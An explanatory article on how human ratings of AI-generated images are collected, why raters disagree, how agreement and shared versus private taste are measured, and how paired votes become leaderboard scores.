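# Measuring aesthetic preference for AI-generated images: how ratings are collected and why raters disagree

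## What a rating of a generated image is meant to measure

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. The companies and researchers who build these models want to know which pictures people find attractive. No instrument measures this directly, so they show generated images to people, called raters, and collect scores or choices. They use the answers to pick the images a model learns from, to steer its training and to rank it against its competitors. Raters often disagree, and much of the research on these ratings is about why.

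Consider one question. The prompt asks for a jazz concert poster, two models each produce an image, and five raters say which they prefer. Three pick the left one and two pick the right. Splits like this are common. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated posters, logos, flyers and similar work. The votes came out like this, next to what five coin flips would give:

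| Vote | Designers | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Unanimous votes were almost three times as common as chance would produce, so the designers did share some preferences, but nearly half the pairs still split 3–2.

Raters may have split over the jazz poster for several reasons. A rater may have clicked the wrong button, stopped paying attention, or had no preference and picked one anyway. The raters may also have understood the question differently. "Better" can mean prettier, closer to the prompt, or free of errors such as a sixth finger, so *What Makes a Good Generated Image* (2025) replaces the single question with six, on aesthetics, composition, style, rendering artifacts, anatomy and whether the requested objects appear.

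Raters also use scales differently. This can't reverse an either/or choice, but it affects ratings that use numbers or record strength of preference. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) gave 20 designers four options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". One designer chose the two extreme options 0.17% of the time, and another chose them 93.67% of the time. Raters may also like different things. When Peng and colleagues asked designers to explain their choices on pairs of app screens that had evenly split them, some wanted dark themes and others light ones, and some wanted dense layouts and others sparse ones.

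A single round of voting can't distinguish these explanations, but further rounds could. If the same five people vote again next week, a disagreement caused by a slip should mostly not recur, while one caused by taste should. If the question becomes "which is more attractive, ignoring the prompt?", a disagreement about what the question meant should shrink.

### What the ratings are for

How much the cause of a rating matters depends on how the rating is used. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from the Chinese technology company Baidu, covers several uses in one project.

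To filter its data before training a model, Baidu taught a program to imitate human judgements of appeal, scored every image in its collection, sorted the images into 10,000 categories, and showed the model the higher-scoring images more often. This method requires one score per image that is comparable across snapshots, anime and product photos. Random error in individual ratings does little harm here, but a consistent bias skews the whole training set. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited a widely used aesthetic predictor, a program that scores an image's appeal without reading the prompt. It found that 50 volunteers had supplied 87.4% of the ratings in one of the predictor's sources. In another source, the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, and training on average ratings discards information about that disagreement.

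Later in the process, Baidu used paired judgements to adjust the model directly, with a method that pushes it towards the preferred image of a pair and away from the rejected one. Here, whether the preference is real matters far more than how appealing each image is on its own, because the winner of a 3–2 vote gets the same label as the winner of a 5–0 vote unless someone weights them differently.

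Baidu's evaluators compared nine models, marking images pass or fail on seven dimensions. ERNIE-Image came second with a total of 5.07, just ahead of Seedream 5.0 with 5.03. A single rater's mistake barely affects an average like that, but a gap of 0.04 is reliable only with a great many ratings, and even then only for people and prompts like the ones in the test.

A company also has to choose what its product draws when the user specifies no style. To make that choice, it needs to know how many users would dislike the result, which a mean score doesn't give. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025) cite an estimate that up to 30% of the rankings in a benchmark may go against a given user's taste. They also suggest that a look common on photo-sharing sites has arguably become the default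 for commercial image generators.

### Scores and choices

On a rating scale, the rater judges one image at a time and gives it a number. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, used a slider with five marks (bad, poor, fair, good, excellent) and collected ratings from 15 people for each of about 5,000 images. In a paired choice, the rater sees two images and says which is better. The two methods can give different answers even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the five raters had scored the jazz posters from 1 to 5:

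| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |

The left poster wins the vote 3–2, but the two posters have the same average score. Neither result shows that two of the five raters strongly dislike the left poster. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that ratings can have the same mean whether raters closely agree or are sharply polarised.

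Baidu chose pairwise comparisons because a rater's idea of what deserves a 7 shifts during a session, so early and late scores don't match. Choosing between two images on the screen avoids this score drift. However, the choice doesn't show whether both images are good or both are terrible, and the number of possible pairs grows rapidly with the number of images (5,000 images make about 12.5 million pairs). Turning a sample of choices into one score per image requires a statistical model, often the Bradley-Terry model.

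Comparing two images isn't always easier for raters than scoring one. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) concerns how disability organisations want generated images to portray their members. The organisations' raters found it hard to compare two images that failed in different ways, so the researchers went back to a five-point scale.

### Two measures of agreement

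Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Say that one rater ranks four images A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Four images make six pairs. The raters order four of those pairs the same way (A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D) and two the opposite way (A–B, C–D). Tau is the difference divided by the total:

tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Kendall's tau is +1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two raters order the same way is (1 + tau) / 2. For overall preference, the designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues had a mean tau of about 0.16, so two designers ordered a pair of images the same way about 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

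Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance. It also copes with gaps, and Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend it where not every rater sees every item. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each judge five pairs, answering "left" or "right". They both answer "left" on two pairs, both answer "right" on two, and disagree on one, so observed disagreement is 1/5. Their ten answers include five lefts and five rights, so two answers drawn at random would differ 5/9 of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1/5)/(5/9) = 0.64, lower than the raw agreement of 80%.

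The correction for chance can be large. Suppose two raters mark ten images pass or fail, and both pass nine but disagree on the tenth. They agree 90% of the time, but 19 of their 20 answers are passes, so chance alone would produce 90% agreement, and alpha is 0. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the designers agreed on 62.4% of the paired choices on average, which gives an alpha of 0.25.

A low value of either statistic can have different causes. Zhu and colleagues point out that similar disagreement can come from random answers, a weak shared preference combined with noise, or groups that each have consistent tastes but disagree with one another.

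### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats. If the same person rates the same images twice, the match between the two sets of ratings is that person's retest reliability. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders agreed, but their ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would recognise as a measure of violence.

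Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument, and the individual measurements. For image ratings, the concept might be "appeal", the definition a statement of whose liking counts and in what respect, the instrument a slider, and a measurement one rater's 4. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. A team that never wrote down what it meant by appeal cannot check whether the slider measured it.

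*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* separates defining good representation from measuring it. Each organisation first defined good representation by assembling 400 annotated photographs of its community. The researchers then collected ratings and trained a program to predict them. They checked whether the program's scores matched the community's own ratings of images outside the training set (predictive validity). They also checked whether it worked as a filter for poor images (consequential validity), since a program that predicts ratings well could still discard the wrong images.

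### Disagreement as noise or as signal

The obvious way to handle a 3–2 vote is to record only that the left image won. Kraus and Kroll call this treating disagreement as noise, meaning unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. Researchers who take this approach accept the majority vote, have the raters discuss their disagreement, bring in a tie-breaker, or drop the disputed items. All of these methods assume that each item has a single right answer.

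Some rating tasks, such as counting the words in a document, have a right answer. Good guidelines can settle most disagreements about what a photograph shows, though real ambiguities remain. But people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs to decide whether a sentence is sexist, and Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement in such cases is informative and researchers should keep it. For example, researchers could train a model on the share of raters who preferred each image (such as 60% for the left one) instead of only on which image won.

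Not every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, since people misclick on these questions too. A researcher should first remove as much error as possible, with clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions, and then study the disagreement that remains.

How much a rating reflects personal taste would depend on the question, even for one poster. "Is the band's name spelled correctly?" can be checked almost like a word count, while "which do you like?" is a matter of taste. The designers' rankings roughly fit this, with a mean tau of 0.22 for whether the requested text came out right and 0.10 for colour harmony. Still, 0.22 is low for something one can supposedly check. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, and some may have arisen because both images often had the text right and the designers had to break a tie.

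### Three views of what ratings should recover

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = shared taste + private taste + noise

Shared taste is the part of a rating that the image explains and on which raters agree. Private taste is the stable part of one person's judgements that others don't share. Noise is whatever would not recur if the same person judged the same image again. Laboratory studies estimate the size of each part by collecting repeated ratings. Averaging over 15 independent raters shrinks the combined contribution of private taste and noise to about a quarter of what it is for one rater (1/√15 ≈ 0.26). Averaging one person's repeated ratings shrinks only the noise. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which part a rating should measure.

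Many dataset builders want to measure the part of aesthetic preference that people share. AVA, a standard collection of over 250,000 photographs from a competition website, averages many votes per picture and labels each picture high or low quality. This approach treats one person's rating as an unreliable measure of quality and the average of many ratings as a fairly reliable one. Edmund Burke gave an older, philosophical version of this view in the passage reproduced in Lander University's *The Reading Selection from "On Taste"*. He argued that people must have some principles of judgement and sentiment in common, because otherwise they couldn't influence each other's reason or passions enough to sustain ordinary life. He admitted that agreement about taste is much less obvious than agreement about truth.

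Maerten and colleagues think that averaging ratings discards important differences between people's preferences. Current image models, they write, "optimize for the crowd, not the individual", although two people who type the same prompt may want different pictures, and an average of their preferences may suit neither. Peng and colleagues make the same argument about design. They report that programs trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than programs trained on 20 times as much pooled data.

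Hume wrote that sentence to describe a position he then qualified. According to that position, an opinion about a fact can be wrong because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about one object are all correct and arguing about them is pointless. Hume replies that nobody behaves as if this were true. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. He says we remember the equality of tastes only when the two objects are nearly equal.

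Hume concludes that certain qualities are naturally fitted to please, and that people miss them through some defect or lack of practice. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. For Hume, good critics have this delicacy, along with good sense, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Beauty is still a matter of feeling, but some judgements of it are better than others, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* denies that he was a relativist.

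Hume also left room for private taste. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. When tastes differ because of temperament, age or country, both sides can be blameless, and then no standard can settle the disagreement.

Hume also asked how to recognise a true judge, and answered that this is a question of fact, to be argued like any other. Baidu required its annotators, many with backgrounds in art, design or photography, to pass an aesthetic calibration test before they could take part. It found that training alone could not reliably improve people's aesthetic sensitivity; Hume was more hopeful about practice. The test doesn't settle who is a true judge, because whoever writes its answer key has already decided whose taste counts.

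A rater's authority can also come from a mandate to speak for a community. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one designated person per organisation rated the images after building a consensus within the community about how its members wanted to appear. Averaging in ratings from four outsiders might have made the scores steadier, but the scores would no longer have represented the community's own view.

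## Laboratory studies in which people rate the same images twice

Hönekopp's *Once More* (2006), a set of experiments that measured shared and private taste in faces, gives the example of three faces, Peter's, Paul's and Mary's, with average attractiveness scores of 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. A rater called Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7. If she gives Mary another 7 a week later, the first 7 probably reflected her taste rather than a mistake.

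The same reasoning works for a whole group. Suppose the ratings of any two people correlate at 0.40 on average, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in line. That looks like weak agreement. But if each person's ratings also correlate at only 0.40 with their own ratings a week later, people agree with one another as well as they agree with themselves. Everything stable in their ratings is shared, and the rest is noise. If people match their own earlier ratings at 0.80 instead, half of what is stable is private. Writing each rating as shared taste + private taste + noise shows why:

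correlation between two raters = shared / (shared + private + noise)

correlation of a rater with their own earlier ratings = (shared + private) / (shared + private + noise)

Each word stands for the variance, or spread, that the component it names adds to the ratings. Dividing the first line by the second leaves shared / (shared + private), so 0.40 / 0.80 gives one half. Calculating the second line requires a second round of ratings.

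Beauty ratings of three kinds of picture show how much that second round can change the conclusion. Online raters judged 50 faces, 50 unfamiliar computer-made objects or 50 grids of randomly coloured squares, twice each:

| Images | Correlation between two raters | Correlation with own earlier ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Random colour grids | 0.00 | 0.07 |

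After one round of ratings, the objects and the grids would have looked the same, because raters didn't agree at all on either. The second round showed that people had consistent preferences among the objects, which other raters on average didn't share, and hardly any preferences among the grids. An average score is useless for both, but a program trained on one person's ratings could learn something about that person's preferences among the objects and almost nothing about the grids.

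### Splitting the variance

When every rater scores every image twice, a statistical model can split the total variance into components. Four of them matter here:

- The stimulus component is the spread of the images' average scores. It grows when raters agree about which images are good, so it stands for shared taste.
- The judge-by-stimulus component, or interaction, covers cases where a particular rater departs from the average on a particular image and does so both times. Anne's repeated 7 for Mary belongs here. It stands for private taste.
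- The judge component is the spread in overall generosity, since some raters score everything higher than others do.
- Error is whatever changed between the two rounds without a pattern.

A few smaller terms absorb general shifts between sessions, such as a rater growing stricter. From the main components Hönekopp built two "beholder indices", each giving the private share of the variance that is stable over time. They run from 0 (all shared) to 1 (all private):

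first index = interaction / (interaction + stimulus)

second index = (interaction + judge) / (interaction + judge + stimulus)

In his own three experiments, the first index for faces was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.44, so private and shared taste were about equally strong.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract art. They recruited 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, and showed them 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. The women first looked through each set at two seconds per image, to get a feel for the range, and then rated each image from 1 to 7. A week later they did it all again. About half of them had instructions to follow their own taste, and their ratings split like this:

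| | Paintings | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulus | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Judge by stimulus | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Judge | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| First index | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Second index | 0.79 | 0.44 |

For paintings, the first index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74, so private taste made up about three quarters of the stable differences in liking. For faces, it made up a little over a third. Error was about a fifth of the total variance for both, so carelessness doesn't explain why the women disagreed so much more about the paintings. Dividing the correlations is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. For paintings, the ratings of two different women correlated at about 0.20, and the same woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71. The stable part was therefore 28% shared (0.20 / 0.71) and 72% private.

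### Whether a generous rater has different taste

The two indices differ in how they treat someone like Jessica, another of Hönekopp's imaginary raters, who gives Peter, Paul and Mary 1, 2 and 3 both times. She ranks them in the same order as the average rater but scores each two points lower. The first index ignores this gap, which is right if she only uses the scale differently, perhaps keeping the high numbers for film stars. But she may instead find all three less attractive than other people do. She and Anne might both prefer Paul to Peter, for example, but only Anne would go on a date with Paul. The second index counts that difference as taste.

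Hönekopp used response times to test whether raters who give lower scores actually like the faces less. In his third experiment, a computer timed 100 students as they rated 54 faces. They spent longer on the faces that scored well (a correlation of 0.73 across faces). Raters with higher average scores also took somewhat longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31 depending on the sex of the raters and of the faces. If harsh raters liked the faces as much as everyone else and merely gave lower scores, they should have taken just as long. The relationship is weak, and slow raters might be generous for some other reason, but it suggests that part of the difference in average scores reflects real liking. Hönekopp thinks the truth lies somewhere in the middle and reports both indices.

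The random colour grids are a reason to doubt the second index. Raters had almost no repeatable preferences among the grids, yet some raters scored the whole set much higher than others did, and the second index would treat that gap as private taste. Raters with no basis for judging the grids may have settled on different parts of the scale, which seems at least as likely as some people enjoying coloured squares more.

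The choice of index hardly matters for Leder's paintings (0.74 or 0.79), but it can matter a lot elsewhere. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (2024) reports a private share for operatic singing of 0.61 by the first index and 0.89 by the second. Paired choices avoid the dispute over which index to use because they discard differences in how much people like the images overall, even when those differences are real.

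### Guessing what other people like

The remaining women in Leder's experiment were instead told to ignore their own taste and rate each image as they thought people in general would. If a common standard exists and people know it, this should make them agree more.

| | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulus | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
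| Judge by stimulus | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| First index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

For faces, the stimulus component rose and the interaction fell, about as one would expect. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.98, so the women who guessed at popular taste ranked the faces almost exactly as did the women who followed their own taste.

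With paintings the index also fell, but the stimulus component didn't rise. The women set aside some of their personal preferences without agreeing more with each other, and their answers became less repeatable. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.64. Both sets of averages were reliable enough that noise can't explain much of the gap between that and a perfect correlation, so the paintings people expected others to like were often not the ones people liked. The women also thought others were easier to please than themselves, by 0.7 points for paintings and 0.8 for faces.

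Leder and colleagues had no accepted way to put a margin of error on the index, so they could not say whether any of these differences in the index, such as the drop from 0.74 to 0.68, was larger than chance would produce. The correlation of 0.64 is firmer evidence. It suggests that if a company told its annotators to set personal taste aside, hoping for cleaner data, the instruction could work for portraits but produce mostly guesswork for abstract images.

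### How a reliable average hides weak agreement

Before Hönekopp, most researchers on facial attractiveness wrote that people largely agree about it. They usually cited a high value of Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha estimates how closely the average scores from one group of raters would match the average scores from a second group of the same size. If all raters spread their scores about equally,

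Cronbach's alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. Leder's groups had about 48 women each, and on the paintings r was about 0.20:

48 × 0.20 / (1 + 47 × 0.20) = 9.6 / 10.4 = 0.92

This is the value Leder and colleagues report. An alpha of 0.92 sounds like near-unanimity, yet it comes from the same ratings in which private taste outweighed shared taste three to one. Holding r at 0.20 and changing only the number of raters gives:

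| Raters | Cronbach's alpha |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.79 |
| 48 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

In Hönekopp's more extreme example, 80 raters whose ratings correlate at just 0.10 reach 0.90. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) recommends that researchers consider other measures. Those used in the paper include the average correlation between pairs of raters and each rater's correlation with their own earlier ratings, which limits how well raters could agree with one another.

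Cronbach's alpha describes the average rating, which is enough for filtering training images but little help in predicting whether a particular user will like a picture. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected beauty ratings of 900 photographs from 757 people online. When they split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average scores correlated at 0.976, while two individual raters' scores correlated at about 0.40. In Hönekopp's second experiment, with 60 faces and 31 raters, one person ranked the face the group liked best 30th.

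Even specialists may not notice which images divide people. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024) presents two groups of four pictures with the same mean beauty rating. Ratings of one group (a bull terrier, some tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef) had twice the variance of ratings of the other. Members of the researchers' own laboratory looked at both groups and did not notice the difference.

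### Which images people agree about

Faces and abstract paintings differ in many ways, so Leder's comparison doesn't show what causes the gap. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) tested five kinds of image. People agreed a good deal about faces and natural landscapes, and much less about artworks and the interiors and exteriors of buildings. In a second experiment, the same people judged landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about landscapes. They were equally consistent with their own earlier ratings for both kinds of image, so the disagreement about buildings came from differences in taste rather than inattention.

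*Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a further task in which people could press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen for longer. Agreement was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes, so the way people use rating scales probably doesn't explain the result. Vessel suggests that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of them have consequences in daily life, whereas little depends on whether someone likes a façade. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test what causes the agreement. Weinberger, Christensen and colleagues (2021) also found that responses to natural landscapes varied less than responses to built environments.

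How much raters agree depends on more than subject matter, however. Brielmann and Pelli had 59 people rate 45 of their photographs twice. They calculated that shared taste explained 33% of the variance for scenes, 24% for objects and only 21% for pictures of people. Many of the pictures of people showed dramatic situations rather than the plain portraits that face researchers use, and some showed naked couples, whom women tended to rate as much more beautiful than men did.

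Brielmann and Pelli attributed 19% of the overall variation in ratings to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to unrepeatable variation. Their personal share is far larger than in Hönekopp's even division for faces, but much of the gap arises because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations before comparing them. A squared correlation between two raters measures how well one person's ratings predict another's, and it understates what the two have in common because the first person's ratings also contain personal taste and noise. Without the squaring, correlations of about 0.40 between raters and about 0.88 between a rater's first and second ratings imply that roughly 45% of the stable variance is shared. The raters also gave both sets of scores on the same day, when some would have remembered their first answers, and this would inflate the personal share.

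How much raters agree depends on the question they are asked as well as on the picture. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, asked 100 students to rate three abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Winter on 14 scales, in two sessions at least two days apart. The first index was 0.86 for liking and 0.97 for interest, but 0.34 for whether a work looked warm or cold and 0.41 for happy or sad. The students therefore shared little in what they liked but mostly agreed on which work looked warm. When the researchers showed only the black lines from each work, the index for warm–cold rose to 0.96, presumably because the colours had made the works look warm or cold.

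Half of these students were studying art history. If Hume was right that practice and comparison make better critics, the art history students should have agreed with one another more than the psychology students did. They agreed slightly more on liking (0.81 against 0.91) and slightly less on warmth (0.37 against 0.31), and there was no consistent pattern across the scales. Students are a weak test of expertise, as Specker and colleagues admit, but the result is consistent with the low agreement among professional designers who compared generated posters.

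Two groups with the same index can still disagree in different ways. Everyone in one group might prefer figurative pictures to abstract ones, some more strongly than others, while a minority of the other group prefers abstract ones. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, fitted models of both kinds of disagreement to ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, and checked which better predicted the ratings of people whose data had not been used to fit the models. For faces, differences in the strength of preferences were enough to predict the ratings. For artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority on abstract versus figurative pictures. That share was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks, so it depends on the raters at least as much as on the art.

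Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people have opposed tastes. Jokes had the weakest shared preferences of all the datasets, yet allowing for reversed preferences barely improved Higashi's predictions for them. The distinction matters when choosing a default style for an image generator, because the most popular style will please nearly everyone to some degree if users differ only in emphasis, but will put off a quarter of them if that quarter has reversed preferences.

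### How the choice of images changes the answer

Every index above depends on which images the researchers picked. Hönekopp showed this by recalculating his results with only some of the faces. One subset held the half with middling average scores, and the other held the most and least attractive quarters. The figures are averages over his three experiments:

| Faces included | Stimulus | Judge by stimulus | First index |
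| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middling faces only | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| All faces | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Highest and lowest only | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The interaction hardly changed, so the raters had about as much private taste as before. The index rose from 0.35 to 0.84 only because there was less shared taste to compare it with. Hönekopp imagines a set containing only Leonardo DiCaprio and George Clooney. Their average scores would barely differ, but many people would firmly prefer one to the other, so almost all the stable variance would count as private taste. Hume made a similar point about nearly equal objects.

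The same thing should happen with generated images. A test that mixes pictures from an old, weak model with pictures from a recent one will show a lot of shared taste, because nearly everyone prefers the recent model's pictures. A test between two leading models, whose pictures are all polished, will show mostly private taste and noise, even if each rater's preferences stay the same.

This objection weakens some of the findings about art more than others. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose paintings that varied in how much people liked them, which should have lowered the index, but it was still 0.74. Specker and colleagues chose three fairly similar works, which should have raised it. The works may also have differed more in warmth than in appeal, which alone would produce a lower index for warm–cold than for liking. When they repeated the experiment with 50 new people, the index for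 happy–sad fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while the index for liking barely changed (0.86 to 0.85). They advise readers to consider only whether an index is above or below one half.

More images would have helped. Simulations of this kind of experiment suggest using at least 30 images and 60 raters for reasonable precision, and extra images often help more than extra raters when measuring agreement. Two rounds of rating may also be too few. When 19 students rated 66 faces for beauty ten times, the private share ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 depending on which two rounds were used, and it stabilized only after about six rounds. Most of the experiments described here stopped at two, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 deserves little weight, though the larger one between 0.36 and 0.74 probably deserves some.

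The raters were also a narrow group. Leder's were women aged 19 to 33 judging men's faces, Specker's were students in Vienna, and many of Hönekopp's were German undergraduates. Brielmann and Pelli recruited a wider range of Americans online, though they were still more educated and liberal than the country overall. Raters from more varied backgrounds might well disagree more. Hönekopp found only a modest increase in disagreement when he included Asian, Black and white raters and faces, but 31 people are too few to represent three populations.

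### The missing study of generated images

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used repeated ratings to separate shared taste, private taste and noise for AI-generated images. The closest recent study, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), had 30 people in their twenties rate photographs from 1 to 5 and then rate some again after an interval. The researchers also built a program that interviewed each person about their preferences and learned from their ratings. Its predictions differed from a person's scores by 0.55 points on average. The person's own second ratings were further off, and predictions by other people who had studied that person's ratings were the furthest off.

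Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can, but noise in the ratings could also explain their result. A program that perfectly predicted a person's stable taste would miss their first rating only by the noise in that rating. The person's second rating has its own noise, so it would typically miss the first by about 1.4 times as much (the square root of 2). A program can therefore beat a person's second attempt without having any information about their taste that they lack. The experiment does show that people's ratings of ordinary photographs shift by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which limits how accurately any program could appear to predict them.

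The figures for paintings and faces can't be applied to generated images. A typical set of generated images mixes portraits, landscapes and abstract designs, and some have extra fingers or garbled lettering that nearly everyone would mark down. Both the mix of subjects and these flaws would change the index. A small study could measure the index for generated images directly. Sixty people rating 30 images three times would produce 5,400 ratings, about 7% of the number that Maerten and colleagues gathered.

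## Paired choices, public votes and the rankings made from them

The laboratory studies had a few dozen people rate the same images twice. The best-known rankings of text-to-image models use far more people, who compare pairs of images and seldom see the same pair again. A formula then turns their votes into one score per model. Developers advertise these scores. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the previous version.

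### From votes to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive number, called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A poster with strength 3 should beat a poster with strength 1 in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of votes. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 also give 75%.

To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess, calculates how many wins it predicts for each model, and adjusts the strengths until the predicted wins match the actual wins. Two models can get comparable scores even if raters never compared them directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other models.

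Most leaderboards convert strengths to Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. The gap between two models depends on how often one beats the other:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A model that wins 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, and 400 × log₁₀(7/3) is about 147 points.

| Win rate | Gap in Elo points |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |

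Microsoft's 79 points therefore mean that voters should prefer the new version to the old one about 61% of the time.

Some scores in the thousands are not Elo points. A 2025 leaderboard from Rapidata, a company that sells human annotation, gave OpenAI's 4o image model a Bradley-Terry score of 1,223, on a scale where an average model gets about 1,000. If these were Elo points, the model would win 78% of comparisons with an average model. It won 154,132 of 280,080 comparisons, or 55%, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula gives if the scores are raw strengths (1,223 / (1,223 + 1,000)).

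### What one score per model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a single strength, the same for every voter. It follows that odds multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one. Real voters needn't oblige. Suppose three people rank three images like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
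| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Image A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one, forming a majority cycle. Each voter is consistent, but no set of scores can represent the group, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The formula's best fit gives all three images the same strength and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would for three images that nobody could tell apart. Researchers have tested whether real raters form cycles in a study of professional designers.

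A score can also hide disagreement when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which gives a 70-point gap in their scores. This could happen because everyone leans slightly towards A and would pick it six times out of ten, or because 60% of people love A and 40% hate it.

Asking the same people again would show whether they have a slight lean or a firm preference. People who choose one image 60% of the time would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with firm preferences would nearly always repeat their answer. Public voting isn't set up for this. Arena, the largest public leaderboard, draws a new pair of models after every vote, according to its *FAQ*.

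The basic formula doesn't allow for ties, so a common workaround is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If 20% of voters prefer A and the other 80% can't choose, A again ends up with 60%. Extended versions of the formula avoid this by estimating how large a difference has to be before voters notice it.

### Whose votes and whose prompts

Arena, formerly called LMArena, lets anyone enter a prompt and compare the outputs of two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names after the visitor votes, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. It earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

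Visitors write the prompts, so they also decide what the test covers. When Arena analysed over 4 million image prompts in early 2026, about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 10% for 3D work. The ranking changed with the kind of prompt. One of Alibaba's Qwen models was 13th overall but 6th for portraits, while FLUX.2 [dev], from Black Forest Labs, did well on commercial design and lettering but poorly on portraits. Even if all visitors had the same taste, a model's overall score would therefore depend partly on how many of them asked for each kind of image.

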